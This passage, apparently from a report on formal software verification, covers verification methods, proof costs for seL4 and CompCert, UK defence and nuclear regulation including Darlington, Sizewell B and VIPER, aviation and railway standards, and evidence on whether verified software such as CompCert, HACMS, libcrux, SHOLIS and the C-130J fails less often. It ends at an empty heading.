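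Each added variable multiplies the number of states the tool must check. To model the lag, the tool must track the current level and the previous two, which gives up to 801³ (about 514 million) combinations. Ten independent tanks, even without lag, have 801¹⁰ (about 10²⁹). Tools reduce these numbers by treating many similar states as one, but large systems still have too many to check. Engineers then simplify the model, and each simplification adds to the trusted base.

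Static analysis with guarantees calculates with whole ranges instead of listing states. Suppose the level starts at exactly 7.5 m. After one minute it lies between 7.5 and 8 m, and after two, between 7.2 and 8.5 m. Another round of calculation leaves that range unchanged, so the tool has found the invariant automatically. If a range keeps growing, the tool can jump to a wider one that is certain to contain all the later ones. Alur and colleagues used this technique, called widening, for their tank.

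Ranges that are too wide are safe but cause false alarms. Suppose the program stores its decision in a variable named "pump" and the tool tracks each variable separately. The tool then doesn't connect the pump with the level, so it has to allow for a pump that is off at 8.5 m or on at 7.2 m. Its range for the level becomes 6.4 to 9 m after one minute and 5.6 to 9.5 m after two, so it warns of an overflow that can't happen. An engineer has to examine the warning or choose a more precise but slower analysis. Many popular code scanners instead look for suspicious patterns and can miss faults, so a clean report from them doesn't guarantee that the program has none.

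Deductive proof can establish the most. It goes back largely to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, whose work Jones and Thomas regard as a foundation of much of the field. In his scheme, each piece of code comes with a condition that must be true before it runs and another that will be true afterward. For one pass of the tank program, both conditions are that the level is between 7.2 and 8.5 m. A tool breaks the claim into small logical statements, here the two cases, and an automatic solver or a person proves each one. Because the proof deals with conditions instead of individual states, the method works for unlimited numbers of states and for detailed specifications of everything a program should do.

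When a deductive proof fails, the reason may be unclear. The program might be wrong, the invariant might be too weak, or the solver might have failed to prove a true statement. When a model checker finds an error, it produces a run of the program that violates the property, which is much easier to act on.

Heiser (2019), in *Verification and seL4*, describes this kind of proof as very labor-intensive but also cites work in which automatic solvers proved simple systems fully correct, so the boundaries between the methods are not fixed. All three methods work best on code with explicit branches like those of the tank program, and neural networks need their own techniques.

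### Why Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out

Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Skeptics sometimes cite the theorem as proof that program verification is impossible.

No checker can tell, for every possible controller, whether it will ever let the water in the tank rise above 9 m. For any program Q, one could write a controller that runs the tank properly while carrying out Q one step at a time in the background, and that turns the pump off for good if Q finishes. With steady inflow, the water will rise above 9 m if and only if Q finishes. A checker that worked for every controller could therefore tell, for any program, whether it ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure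 can do this.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. A particular program can still have a proof, and the tank controller clearly has one. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real controller has finitely many states, so in principle a computer could check them all, but this is impractical because a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states.

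Developers get around the theorem mainly by writing programs that are easy to reason about. Klein and colleagues banned several features of the C language from their kernel, including "goto" jumps and calls to functions that are determined only while the program runs. They also handled hardware interrupts only at a few chosen points, so the proof didn't have to account for one at every instruction. With these restrictions, they proved that every request to the kernel eventually finishes, a property that Turing showed cannot be decided for programs in general.

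A tool can also be allowed to stop without producing a result. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C into machine code. Whether a translation preserves a program's behavior is undecidable in general, so a program that checks translations must sometimes reject a correct one, which is inconvenient but safe. One step of CompCert assigns variables to the processor's few fast storage slots. An unverified routine looks for a good arrangement, and a small verified checker then checks that variables that need separate slots don't share one. If the check fails, compilation stops. Leroy found the checker easier to verify than the routine.

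The developer should supply the safety proof to regulators, because an inspector who receives an arbitrary program may never find one, even if the program is safe.

### What proof cost when people did it by hand

The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler are the standard examples of programs with large hand-made proofs. Both teams used a proof assistant, software in which people build a proof step by step while the computer checks it. The figures in the table come from the original papers.

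| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | About 5,900 lines in the language of the Coq proof assistant |
| Proof | 200,000 lines for the Isabelle proof assistant | About 32,000 lines of Coq, plus 4,200 that define the languages involved |
| Effort | About 20 person-years for the proof and 2.2 for design and code | About 3 person-years for everything |

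Published figures for seL4 and CompCert vary. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives about 25 person-years for design, documentation, code and proof together, with the proof covering 7,500 lines of the C code. CompCert had grown to about 100,000 lines of Coq and six person-years of work by 2018, according to Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

The CompCert compiler needed about five lines of proof for each line of code, and the seL4 kernel needed about 23 for each line of C. The ratios differ partly because Leroy wrote CompCert in the proof assistant's own language, which lacks C's pointers into memory. A kernel has to manage memory directly and run fast. Its parts also depend on one another, so the seL4 team had to prove that no operation in the kernel could break an invariant that another part relied on.

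Klein and colleagues wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel does, in which, for example, the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run. They also wrote a more detailed description of how the kernel does it, in which the scheduler picks by priority and in turn. The proof had two stages. The first showed that the detailed description allows nothing that the abstract one forbids, and the second showed that the C code does nothing that the detailed description forbids. The first stage took eight person-years, about 80% of it spent on invariants, and the second took less than three. The remaining nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

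For that reason the team expected a second kernel to need only six person-years of proof, or eight including design and code. The eight-year total would be about twice the team's estimate for an ordinary kernel with no proof. The team also cited an industry rule of thumb that certification at a high security level costs $10,000 a line. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $87 million and provide weaker assurance than the proof. The team was predicting how its own method would do next time, so its estimates are probably optimistic.

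Even so, nobody could have verified a whole control system this way. At the team's rate of 7,500 lines in 20 person-years, ten million lines would take about 27,000 person-years, or 8,000 at the faster rate the team hoped for. It is more practical to prove only the part that matters for safety. A verified kernel can isolate that part, for example by stopping a faulty display program from overwriting the memory of the program that controls the valves. One person might prove a valve program of a few hundred lines in about a year.

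Later projects verified more code per line of proof. *Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) describes nine years of work on verified software for secure internet connections. The project's largest library has about 245,000 lines of source, including specifications and proofs, and produces about 135,000 lines of verified C and assembly. Across the project, automatic solvers prove about 622,000 separate statements in a two-hour build. The project had advantages that a waterworks might not, such as a large team of specialists and cryptographic routines with clear mathematical specifications. It also never finished one of its main goals, a machine-checked proof of the protocol two computers use to set up a secure connection. AI has since taken over much of the proof writing, so these figures are mostly a historical baseline.

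Changing a program can invalidate its proof, so updates require extra work. When the seL4 team added a simple new operation to the kernel, the programming took a day and the proof less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and updating the proof took about a person-year. A regulator that accepts a proof of one version therefore needs a new proof for each update, and the vendor can't tell from the size of an update how much work the new proof will take.

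## What happened when governments required proof

Proof was still expensive when governments first required it. Britain's Ministry of Defence required it in contracts, and nuclear regulators in Canada and Britain insisted on mathematical checks of the software that shuts down a reactor. Aviation and railway authorities allowed or recommended proof but did not require it.

### Britain's defense standard 00-55

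Defence Standard 00-55 bound only suppliers whose contracts cited it, but the ministry was a large customer. According to Tierney's *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (1991), the idea for the standard took shape inside the ministry in the early 1980s. In April 1989 a member of Parliament asked whether the standard would make formal methods mandatory. The minister answered that consultation would settle how far it did (Hansard, 1989).

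The draft came out the next month. It required suppliers to formally specify and verify safety-critical software, as Jones and Thomas recount. Another minister, quoted in Hansard, told Parliament that Britain had taken the lead in the field and that NATO was drawing on the draft for its own guidelines. The ministry also hoped to align military and civil standards.

Several defense companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw the draft, but it published an interim standard in April 1991. According to Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, one industry representative after another said at the launch that the standard would not work and should not be tried. Amey, who worked for Praxis, a company that sold formal methods, complains that they proposed nothing in its place. Some of their objections were probably fair, since few engineers in 1991 could write a proof and the tools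 were slow.

The interim standard kept the requirement but recognized two grades of proof. A supplier could give a full formal proof or a "rigorous argument" that outlined one. The rigorous argument was cheaper to produce but left more to the reader's judgment.

The ministry made the interim standard mandatory for SHOLIS, a system that tells a ship's crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land in the current wind and sea. Praxis wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and the code in SPARK, a form of the Ada programming language restricted to support proof. It then proved that the code met the specification. Amey cites the project as evidence that suppliers could follow the standard without exorbitant cost.

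Amey acknowledges that the proof had gaps. It did not show that the program always finishes its calculations. The system also had to keep working while someone removed a circuit board and put it back, a requirement that Z could not express. Requirements of this kind led to a few late problems. SHOLIS shows that a willing specialist could comply with the standard, but it is weak evidence of what a reluctant supplier would have done.

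The Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) replaced the interim version of 1991. It widened the scope from safety-critical software to "safety related" software, with lighter demands where less was at stake. It still required formal specification and design, along with structured design methods, static analysis and testing, according to the software company Escher Technologies. Jones and Thomas note that it also included worked examples from SHOLIS for suppliers to follow.

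### From a required method to a required result

In April 2005 the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete and began relying on a companion standard, 00-56, which had become goal-based. Under 00-56 a supplier must produce a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

According to *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, the supplier's argument must show that the safety requirements are complete and accurate, that the software meets them, and that each one can be traced back to a hazard and forward to the code. The software must also be free of basic errors such as division by zero. A proof is good evidence that software meets its requirements, but the supplier may offer other evidence instead.

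The change let the ministry judge software in context. A prescriptive rule requiring proof applies equally to a new 500-line controller and to a commercial product written without proof in mind. The controller's supplier can comply at little cost, but the commercial product's supplier may have to rewrite it from scratch.

But a goal-based rule also gives suppliers room to argue that proof isn't worth the money. Menon and colleagues call any gap in the evidence an "assurance deficit", and a supplier can justify one by showing that closing it would cost far more than the benefit. Suppose a proof would cost £2 million, and the supplier estimates that it would cut the chance of a £100 million accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The expected benefit is £100 million × 0.0005 = £50,000, so the ministry would accept the gap. If the supplier had instead estimated that proof would cut the chance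 from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40, the expected benefit would be £2.5 million, and the ministry would not accept the gap. Testing usually can't show which estimate is right when failures are rare.

Project teams also lacked guidance on how to judge a safety case. Menon and colleagues mention the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, where the ministry's team struggled to determine whether the engine-control and cockpit-display software was safe. That trouble began in 1995, when the ministry ordered eight of these helicopters without contracting for the software evidence it would need to certify them. Better guidance could not have supplied that evidence, and the helicopters spent years in storage after delivery.

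The ministry commissioned more guidance, and a first version appeared in 2009, but useful guidance still "proved elusive", according to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014). The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defense standards. Escher Technologies reports that suppliers often followed it when they had no comparable civil standard. Many of them evidently preferred explicit instructions over working out what an assessor would accept.

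The ministry therefore reissued 00-55 without the old mandate. Jones and Thomas say the new version recommended civil standards, including those for aviation and industrial equipment. The ministry thereby met an aim it had stated in 1989, to align its standards with civil ones.

### Darlington

A regulator that controls a license has more leverage than a buyer. In the 1980s Ontario Hydro, a utility owned by the province, was building four reactors at Darlington, east of Toronto. Each had two independent shutdown systems, one that dropped neutron-absorbing rods into the core and another that injected a neutron-absorbing liquid. AECL, a federally owned company, developed these systems, which were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to be implemented in software.

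*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with people on every side. The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), said in 1982 that it had no objection in principle to computerized shutdown. By 1987 the software existed, but the AECB could not tell whether it met its requirements, which were written in loose English and pseudocode. The board hired David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Queen's University, who recommended restructuring the software. The companies refused, arguing that the code had performed well in tests and that rewriting it might introduce new faults.

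More testing would not have ended the dispute, because engineers can't infer anything about how a program will handle values between the ones they tested. Asmis explains this from the regulator's side in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*. If a reactor's containment building survives a test at 1.15 times its design pressure, engineers can infer that it will survive every lower pressure. But a program may respond correctly to readings of 8.0 and 8.2 and wrongly to 8.1.

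In 1989 the two sides agreed on a mathematical inspection that Parnas had proposed:

1. One team rewrote the requirements as tables. Each entry paired a condition with the output that must follow from it.
2. A second team worked from the code alone and wrote similar tables showing how each routine's outputs depended on its inputs.
3. A third team compared the two sets of tables, and either showed that they agreed or analyzed the difference.
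4. The companies presented the results to the AECB. Its consultant, Richard Taylor, checked the proofs and wrote many independently to see whether the results matched.

For example, the requirements table for the water tank's pump has two entries: on if the reading is at least 8 m, and off if it is lower. Suppose the program calculates a margin (8 minus the reading) and turns the pump on only when the margin is negative. The second team's table would leave out the margin and show the pump on above 8 m and off at 8 m or below. The third team would notice that the tables differ at exactly 8 m and would have to find out whether this matters. Here it doesn't, because a minute of the heaviest inflow would raise the level only to 8.5 m, which is within the invariant.

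The teams did all this by hand and kept the tables in spreadsheets. By the standards of a proof checker, their work was closer to a very thorough mathematical review than to a formal proof. Kelly's *Parnas Tables*, an engineer's account of the work, describes weeks of 60 to 70 hours. The tables for one sample routine with only 34 executable lines took up about 21 pages.

The AECB allowed the plant to run at 1% power in November 1989, after the teams finished the first shutdown system. It approved full power in February 1990, after they finished the second.

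### What Darlington cost and what it found

The inspection took about 35 person-years, according to Craigen and colleagues. They put the verification at 25% of the $16 million (Canadian) spent on the shutdown computers, or $4 million. Kelly's figures are much higher, at more than $18 million for the proof and "upwards of" $30 million for the whole exercise. The $18 million appears to come from a rough calculation:

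60 people × 60 hours a week × 52 weeks × $100 an hour ≈ $18.7 million.

Craigen and colleagues report a peak of 25 to 30 people, about half as many as Kelly assumes, so the lower figure for the inspection is more plausible. The two figures may also cover different work.

On either estimate, the delay probably cost more than the proof. Problems with the shutdown system held up the license for at least two or three months and perhaps as long as a year, at $20 million a month in interest, or between $40 million and $240 million in total. Parnas pointed out that the station also had trouble with vibration and bearings, so the software may not have caused the whole delay. Ontario Hydro agreed to a method it disliked because delay was so expensive. Kelly estimated the interest on the whole station at $1.8 million a day, so even an $18 million proof cost no more than ten days of interest.

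The participants disagreed about what the spending had achieved. Parnas said the review had found a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Craigen and colleagues concluded that the companies had changed the code in a few cases where safety was at issue. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that nobody had found a safety-related problem, and Kelly thought the exercise had not increased safety at all.

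Kelly also complained that the proof ignored the compiler, the timing and the small operating kernel. Asmis confirms part of this, reporting that the AECB relied on testing for the tools that turned program text into executable code, because they had worked reliably elsewhere. That was a reasonable place to stop in 1989, but it means the proof held for the running program only if the compiler worked correctly.

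### Why the regulator ordered a redesign

The letter granting the license also called the software "unsuitable in the longer term" and asked for a redesign. The AECB was worried about the next version, though to Kelly the request seemed perverse, since the companies had just spent a fortune showing that the software was correct. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, explain that after any change the regulator would have had difficulty judging the software without repeating the entire verification. The first license therefore allowed no changes to the shutdown systems, even though they would need some over the decades that a power station runs.

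Ontario Hydro and AECL spent much of the 1990s on new methods and a new design. They listed likely future changes and confined each to a single module, so engineers could alter that module without disturbing the rest. They also checked the software in two smaller steps, comparing the design with the requirements and then the code with the design.

Another technique was to verify a range for each constant instead of a single value. In the tank program, the same proof works for any pump threshold from 1.8 to 8 m, as long as the water starts between 0.8 m below the threshold and 0.5 m above it. An engineer could then lower the threshold from 8 to 7 m without a new proof.

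The regulator also stopped examining everything. It chose a "slice" of the finished software and had the developers walk through it. Since the developers could not predict which slice it would choose, they had to do all of the work properly. Wassyng and colleagues, who had worked on the methods or studied them closely, think checking a slice is enough once the regulator trusts the people and the process.

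Checking only some of a program's modules is better for judging the process than for finding individual faults. The new rod-dropping system had about 60 modules (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003, *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*). If six were faulty and the regulator picked ten at random, the sample would have a 68% chance of including at least one of the six. If only one module were faulty, the chance of picking it would be 17%.

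Britain's nuclear regulator made a similar demand for the Sizewell B reactor, whose protection software had about 100,000 lines of code. Westinghouse had written it without a formal specification, so engineers in Britain translated the English documents into mathematics by hand before using an analysis tool called MALPAS. Jones and Thomas report that the work lasted from 1989 to 1993, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million, or about £70 a line. The work only partly verified the software. In a review, the utility attributed the high cost largely to the manual translation.

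### VIPER and the meaning of "proven"

Customers for the VIPER microprocessor had much less evidence to examine than the regulator at Darlington, which could question every step of the argument. The defense ministry's research establishment at Malvern designed VIPER in the 1980s for safety-critical uses, kept it simple so that people could reason about it, and promoted it as having a proven design.

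A proof about a processor has to connect several descriptions of it. The top one states what each instruction should do. The next describes the main steps in carrying out an instruction, the third shows the chip's blocks and how they connect, and the last specifies the network of logic gates from which the manufacturer makes the chip. If the link between any two levels is missing, the gates may not behave as the top description states.

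Researchers at Cambridge completed a machine-checked proof of the first link and part of a proof of the second, and warned against careless use of the word "verified". In *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor*, written for NASA, Brock and Hunt (1991) acknowledged the great effort behind the chip but found insufficient evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design correct.

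Charter Technologies, a small British company that had licensed the VIPER technology, sued the ministry in 1991. It argued that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation that had cost it money. The dispute was about what the ministry had promised, so the company did not need to show that a VIPER chip had ever malfunctioned. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court decided what "proven" means.

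A regulator that requires a "proof" without defining the term risks the same dispute. It needs to specify which two descriptions the proof must connect and whether a machine has to check every step. Defence Standard 00-55 addressed the second point by distinguishing formal proof from rigorous argument. Even a complete VIPER proof would have extended only to the gate-level design, so it could not have ruled out a manufacturing defect in a particular chip.

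### Aviation and railways

Developers in civil aviation have a reason to choose proof. The industry's main software standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and regulators accept as a way to show compliance. It sets objectives for checking software, and the most apply to Level A software, whose failure could cause a crash. Developers normally meet these objectives through reviews and tests.

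A supplement called DO-333 lets a developer meet some of these objectives by proof instead. The developer must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never confirms a property that is false, and must state the assumptions behind it. Some tests on the actual hardware are still required. The US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA had sponsored work on the idea 18 years before the supplement, in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems* (Rushby, 1993). Airbus used proof in place of some unit tests on A380 software before the supplement came out.

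This approach works because the alternative is expensive. If a decision in Level A code depends on four conditions, the developer needs at least five tests to show that each condition can affect the result, and repairing a fault means running many tests again. Amey reports that Lockheed used a precise specification and SPARK to develop the mission software for its C-130J aircraft at a quarter of the expected cost. The savings came from less testing, especially less retesting. The project followed the previous version of the standard, and Amey's employer sold SPARK. Still, developers who expect similar savings have a reason to use these methods without a mandate.

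When proof is voluntary, companies may withhold good evidence for fear that regulators will come to require it. Thomas attended a meeting at which Britain's air traffic control company discussed whether to give its regulator formal proofs for a new system. Someone objected that the regulator might then demand such strong evidence every time. The company gave the regulator the proofs anyway. A regulator could reduce this fear by promising in advance that a proof will replace certain tests and will not become a requirement for the next product.

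Railway standards go a little further than DO-333. They follow the approach of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, which recommends but does not require formal methods at its highest safety level. At that level, a continuously operating safety function may fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours. Confirming this by testing one copy would take about 34,000 years, so the case for requiring proof is strong. But Jones and Thomas say major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to require it.

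EN 50128, for many years the European standard for railway software, "highly recommended" formal methods at its two highest safety levels. A developer that didn't use them had to justify what it did instead. French engineers were using proof before the standard existed. They developed safety software for the driverless line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998, with the B-method, in which developers refine a specification into code and prove each step. A recommendation works well when the customer already wants proof, but a reluctant developer can usually find an acceptable alternative.

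| Rule | Status of formal methods | What a developer must do without them |
|---|---|---|
| 00-55 (1991 and 1997) | Required for the most critical software | Get the ministry to agree to an exception |
| 00-56 (after 2005) | One possible source of evidence | Argue that other evidence is enough |
| IEC 61508 | Recommended at the highest level | Justify the alternative |
| EN 50128 | Highly recommended at the top two levels | Justify the alternative |
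| DO-178C with DO-333 | Optional, with credit toward certification | Carry out the usual reviews and tests |

### What made a demand enforceable

The demands that worked came from organizations that could refuse the product. The AECB could keep a finished power station idle, and the defense ministry could withhold a contract. Good results alone did not create demand. The US National Security Agency was pleased with a demonstration project it commissioned from Praxis, but Jones and Thomas report that the project led to no further ones for the agency.

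A regulator's or buyer's power to refuse a system is most useful before anyone has built or paid for it. The AECB asked for a redesign in January 1988, and Ontario Hydro still had not agreed to one when the inspection began. By then the idle station was costing the public far more than the inspection would, so the board settled for a proof of the existing code and postponed the redesign. The ministry was in a worse position with the Chinooks, because it could refuse to fly them only after it had bought them.

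Proof was much easier for small programs, and regulators had some control over program size. Canadian rules kept the shutdown systems separate from the computers that ran the reactor. The AECB could therefore demand a mathematical inspection of the shutdown code but not of the much larger control software, for which Asmis considered the method too intensive. If the same program had both run the reactor and shut it down, the inspection might have been impossible. Sizewell B shows that a regulator can also make this demand of a 100,000-line program, if it accepts a partial result and the owner can afford the work.

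None of the nuclear projects started with a precise specification. At Darlington, the companies had to write one while the code and the inspection method kept changing. An engineer there said completion was always "two weeks away". The AECB finally forbade further changes. But requirements can keep changing if the developers use a formal specification from the beginning. On a display system for London's air traffic controllers, Praxis handled hundreds of changes by tracing each one from the specification to the affected code. A stable specification matters most when someone other than the developers has to prove finished software correct.

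The AECB had far fewer staff than the companies it regulated, but it needed only a few people who could judge a proof. Parnas designed the method. Taylor learned the notation in one or two months, then found discrepancies by redoing the companies' work. Specialists closely examined the claim of proof for VIPER only after customers had begun to rely on it. Under 00-56, managers make the final decision on a safety case, usually with advice from an independent safety expert. That can work, but a manager who can't follow the argument has to trust whoever explains it.

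Ontario Hydro's engineers also concluded that the regulator and the developer should agree on the standard of evidence before development starts, and the AECB's side largely shared this view. In 1982 the AECB said only that it had no objection to software and that the system should be kept simple. If it had also asked for a mathematical specification, the developers could have written one along with the code. Instead, the companies had to reconstruct one seven years later, while interest on the station accrued at $20 million a month.

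## Whether verified software fails less often

Regulators and defense buyers started demanding proof before anyone had much data on whether proved software fails less often. Later evidence shows that some kinds of fault become very rare in the parts of a program proved correct. It is much less clear whether this leads to fewer accidents, because most of the evidence comes from single projects and often from the companies that sold the method.

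### Random tests on C compilers

The best comparison of verified and unverified software is between compilers, because the same researchers ran the same tests on both kinds. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran it and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had mistranslated the program.

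Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested, including at first the verified compiler CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert's wrong code came from its front end, which nobody had proved correct. CompCert's model of one processor also left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so the compiler could produce instructions with numbers too large to fit.

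CompCert's developers fixed these faults. The testers then spent about six years of processor time looking for more cases where CompCert produced wrong code and found none. It was the only compiler they tested in which they could no longer find such errors. The comparison may overstate the effect of proof, because CompCert optimizes programs less than the popular compilers do, and each extra optimization is another chance to make a mistake. But the testers had no stake in CompCert and were trying to break it.

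### Attacks on verified aircraft

DARPA funded a similar test of security in its HACMS program, which began in 2012. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe how professional hackers attacked a small quadcopter and took control of the original version. After other teams rebuilt its software with verified components, the hackers had six weeks and the source code but could not break in.

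In a later exercise on an unmanned Boeing helicopter, the attackers started with control of a less critical part of the onboard software. They could crash that part, but they couldn't reach the flight controls from it.

This is good evidence that a verified kernel can contain an intruder. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from proof, because the developers had also redesigned the software to separate its parts. Another team with more time might also have succeeded.

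### Where the remaining bugs are

Bugs in verified systems tend to be in the parts that the proof doesn't cover. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems in which several computers must keep consistent data. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it:

- Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system, the disk and the network. In one system, for example, a crash at the wrong moment while saving data could lose the data.
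- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the tools that ran the proofs, and could make the tools accept an incorrect program.

Several of these bugs could crash a server or give users wrong results, so customers who had bought the systems as "verified" would have had good reason to complain. But the team found no errors in the computers' coordination protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right and were the main thing the developers had proved correct. The team then wrote tests that targeted only the boundary between verified and unverified code, and these could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Such tests take little work, and a regulator could reasonably expect them alongside any proof.

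HACL*, the cryptographic library from Project Everest, shows the same pattern over a longer period. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes its record over nine years of use, including in Firefox and Linux. The library has 135,000 lines of verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, which is only 1.3% of the total.

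The ratio is striking, but Bhargavan helped write the library and doesn't give exact counts. Connecting code also has to handle differences between kinds of computer, so it would probably have more bugs per line than the rest even if none of the code had been verified.

### The dispute over libcrux

In 2026 two companies argued publicly about how much had been proved about libcrux, a newer "verified" cryptographic library. Cryspen develops libcrux, and the messaging app Signal uses it for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. In *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, Bhargavan (2025), Cryspen's chief research scientist, described the part that Signal uses as formally verified to be correct, never to crash, and not to leak secrets through its timing.

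The next month someone reported that libcrux produced wrong results on certain computers. According to Symbolic Software (2026), a security firm, Cryspen fixed the fault without announcing it, and outsiders had to file the security advisory. The firm's Nadim Kobeissi then reviewed the code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), in its latest version, lists 13 flaws in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including the fault reported in 2025, which had made Signal fail to decrypt some messages, and a counter that could return to zero and reuse a number that must never repeat.

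Bhargavan replied that bugs in unverified parts were to be expected, that Cryspen documented which modules it had verified, and that libcrux was still an early release. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

Symbolic Software responded by reporting three errors in the specifications and proofs. One specification's rule for expanding compressed numbers gave 312 for an input where the published standard gives 208. Another specification left out a step of the encryption. The third error was in a proof, which falsely claimed that numbers as large as 4,095 were never larger than 1.

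A proof checker would have rejected the false statement, but the statement was never checked because Cryspen's build system skipped slow proofs by default and accepted their claims. Cryspen's documentation still listed the module as fully verified. In both cases involving specifications, the specification was wrong but the running code was correct, so the errors did not harm any users. Bhargavan's claim about the verified code was therefore close to true of the code that ran on people's phones, though Cryspen's claim to have verified that code was much less accurate.

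The companies also disagreed about conduct. Symbolic Software says Cryspen closed four of its proposed fixes, and that Cryspen's chief executive later adopted them. Cryspen asked reviewers to work with it constructively and be patient while it investigated. Both companies have commercial interests, since Cryspen sells verification services and Symbolic Software sells security reviews, but anyone can check the specification errors against the published standard.

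Kobeissi found the same types of gap in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, whose developers documented the limits of their proofs more systematically and ran the proofs automatically. A follow-up paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), reports gaps between libcrux's source code and the translated version that the proof tools examine. In verification's favor, Cryspen's attempt to verify its code exposed a timing flaw also present in other widely used implementations, according to Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*.

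A regulator who accepts a proof should therefore rerun it with every shortcut turned off. This takes computing time but little expertise, and it would have caught the false statement. Someone still has to compare the specification with the standard or test it on examples, because rerunning a proof doesn't reveal a wrong specification.

### Proof and testing on the same project

The most detailed records of what proof found are from SHOLIS, the helicopter-landing system that Praxis built under Britain's defense standard. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, reports about 330 faults over 19 person-years of work. An earlier paper by King and the same team gives each phase's share of the faults and effort, so one can calculate approximate numbers for each phase.

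| Phase | Faults found | Person-years | Faults per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 53 | 0.5 | 111 |
| Tests of the whole system | 71 | 1.8 | 39 |
| Proofs about the code | 18 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Tests of individual units | 53 | 4.8 | 11 |

Proofs about the specification found faults ten times as fast as unit tests did. But the team did these proofs first, when there were more faults left to find, and never analyzed which faults were serious. Most of the faults found by proofs about the code were errors such as overflows that would have occurred only in very unlikely circumstances. A more important one was that the program could break a rule it was supposed to maintain. After the proof revealed this, a developer reproduced the problem by pressing a few buttons.

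A narrower comparison avoids the problem of timing. While two engineers proved properties of the specification, an independent team studied the same document to write test cases. Both groups put in similar effort over the same period. The provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four, although both teams had already reviewed it. In 11 cases the specification contained contradictory requirements, and in seven it did not cover a possible situation. The provers noticed other faults simply because they had to understand the text thoroughly.

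Testing found faults that proof could not, including errors in two critical calculations where the proof tools of the time couldn't handle rounding. Tests of the whole system found more faults than any other checking phase. These faults often arose because the requirements were wrong or the team had misunderstood them.

King and colleagues say that this was a commercial project, not an experiment. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis. Amey, also of Praxis, adds that nobody reported errors in SHOLIS during sea trials and its first deployment, but doesn't say how many hours that covers. If it was 3,000 hours, for example, the record would show only that failures occur less than about once in 1,000 hours.

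### The C-130J

The figures for the C-130J transport aircraft are better known but less useful. Before buying it, Britain had contractors analyze its most critical software, which different suppliers had written in different programming languages. Andy German of the defense company QinetiQ published the results in the journal CrossTalk (2003) as "anomalies" per thousand lines of code.

| Language | Anomalies per thousand lines |
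|---|---|
| C, averages | 26 to 167 |
| C, worst program | 500 |
| Ada, average | 25 |
| Ada, best (generated automatically) | 4.8 |
| SPARK | 4 |

SPARK did about six times better than average Ada. But the SPARK figure comes from a single program, the aircraft's mission computer, according to Daniels (2014), in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*. Daniels, who helped carry out the analysis, recalls that the anomalies ranged from faults that affected flight safety to spelling mistakes in the documents. German estimated that about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. Suppliers also varied so much that the best C program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program.

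The mission computer is also weak evidence that proof itself reduces faults. Chapman reports in *Industrial Experience with SPARK* that the computer's code had less than a tenth of the industry's normal fault density when it reached the most demanding tests. At that stage the developers had used only flow analysis, which finds errors such as reading a variable before the program has given it a value. Engineers in Britain did the proofs later. Chapman, who worked for the company that sold SPARK, attributes the low fault density to the manufacturer's mature working methods and precise specification as well as to the language.

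The study's other well-known conclusion is that even the most extensive testing leaves these anomalies in place. German based this on finding no difference in anomalies between software at aviation's Level A and software at Level B, which requires less testing. Daniels (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, rejects this conclusion because most of the software had not yet completed certification when the contractors analyzed it. If testing was unfinished, the study can't show which anomalies it would have missed.

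### Paris Metro Line 14

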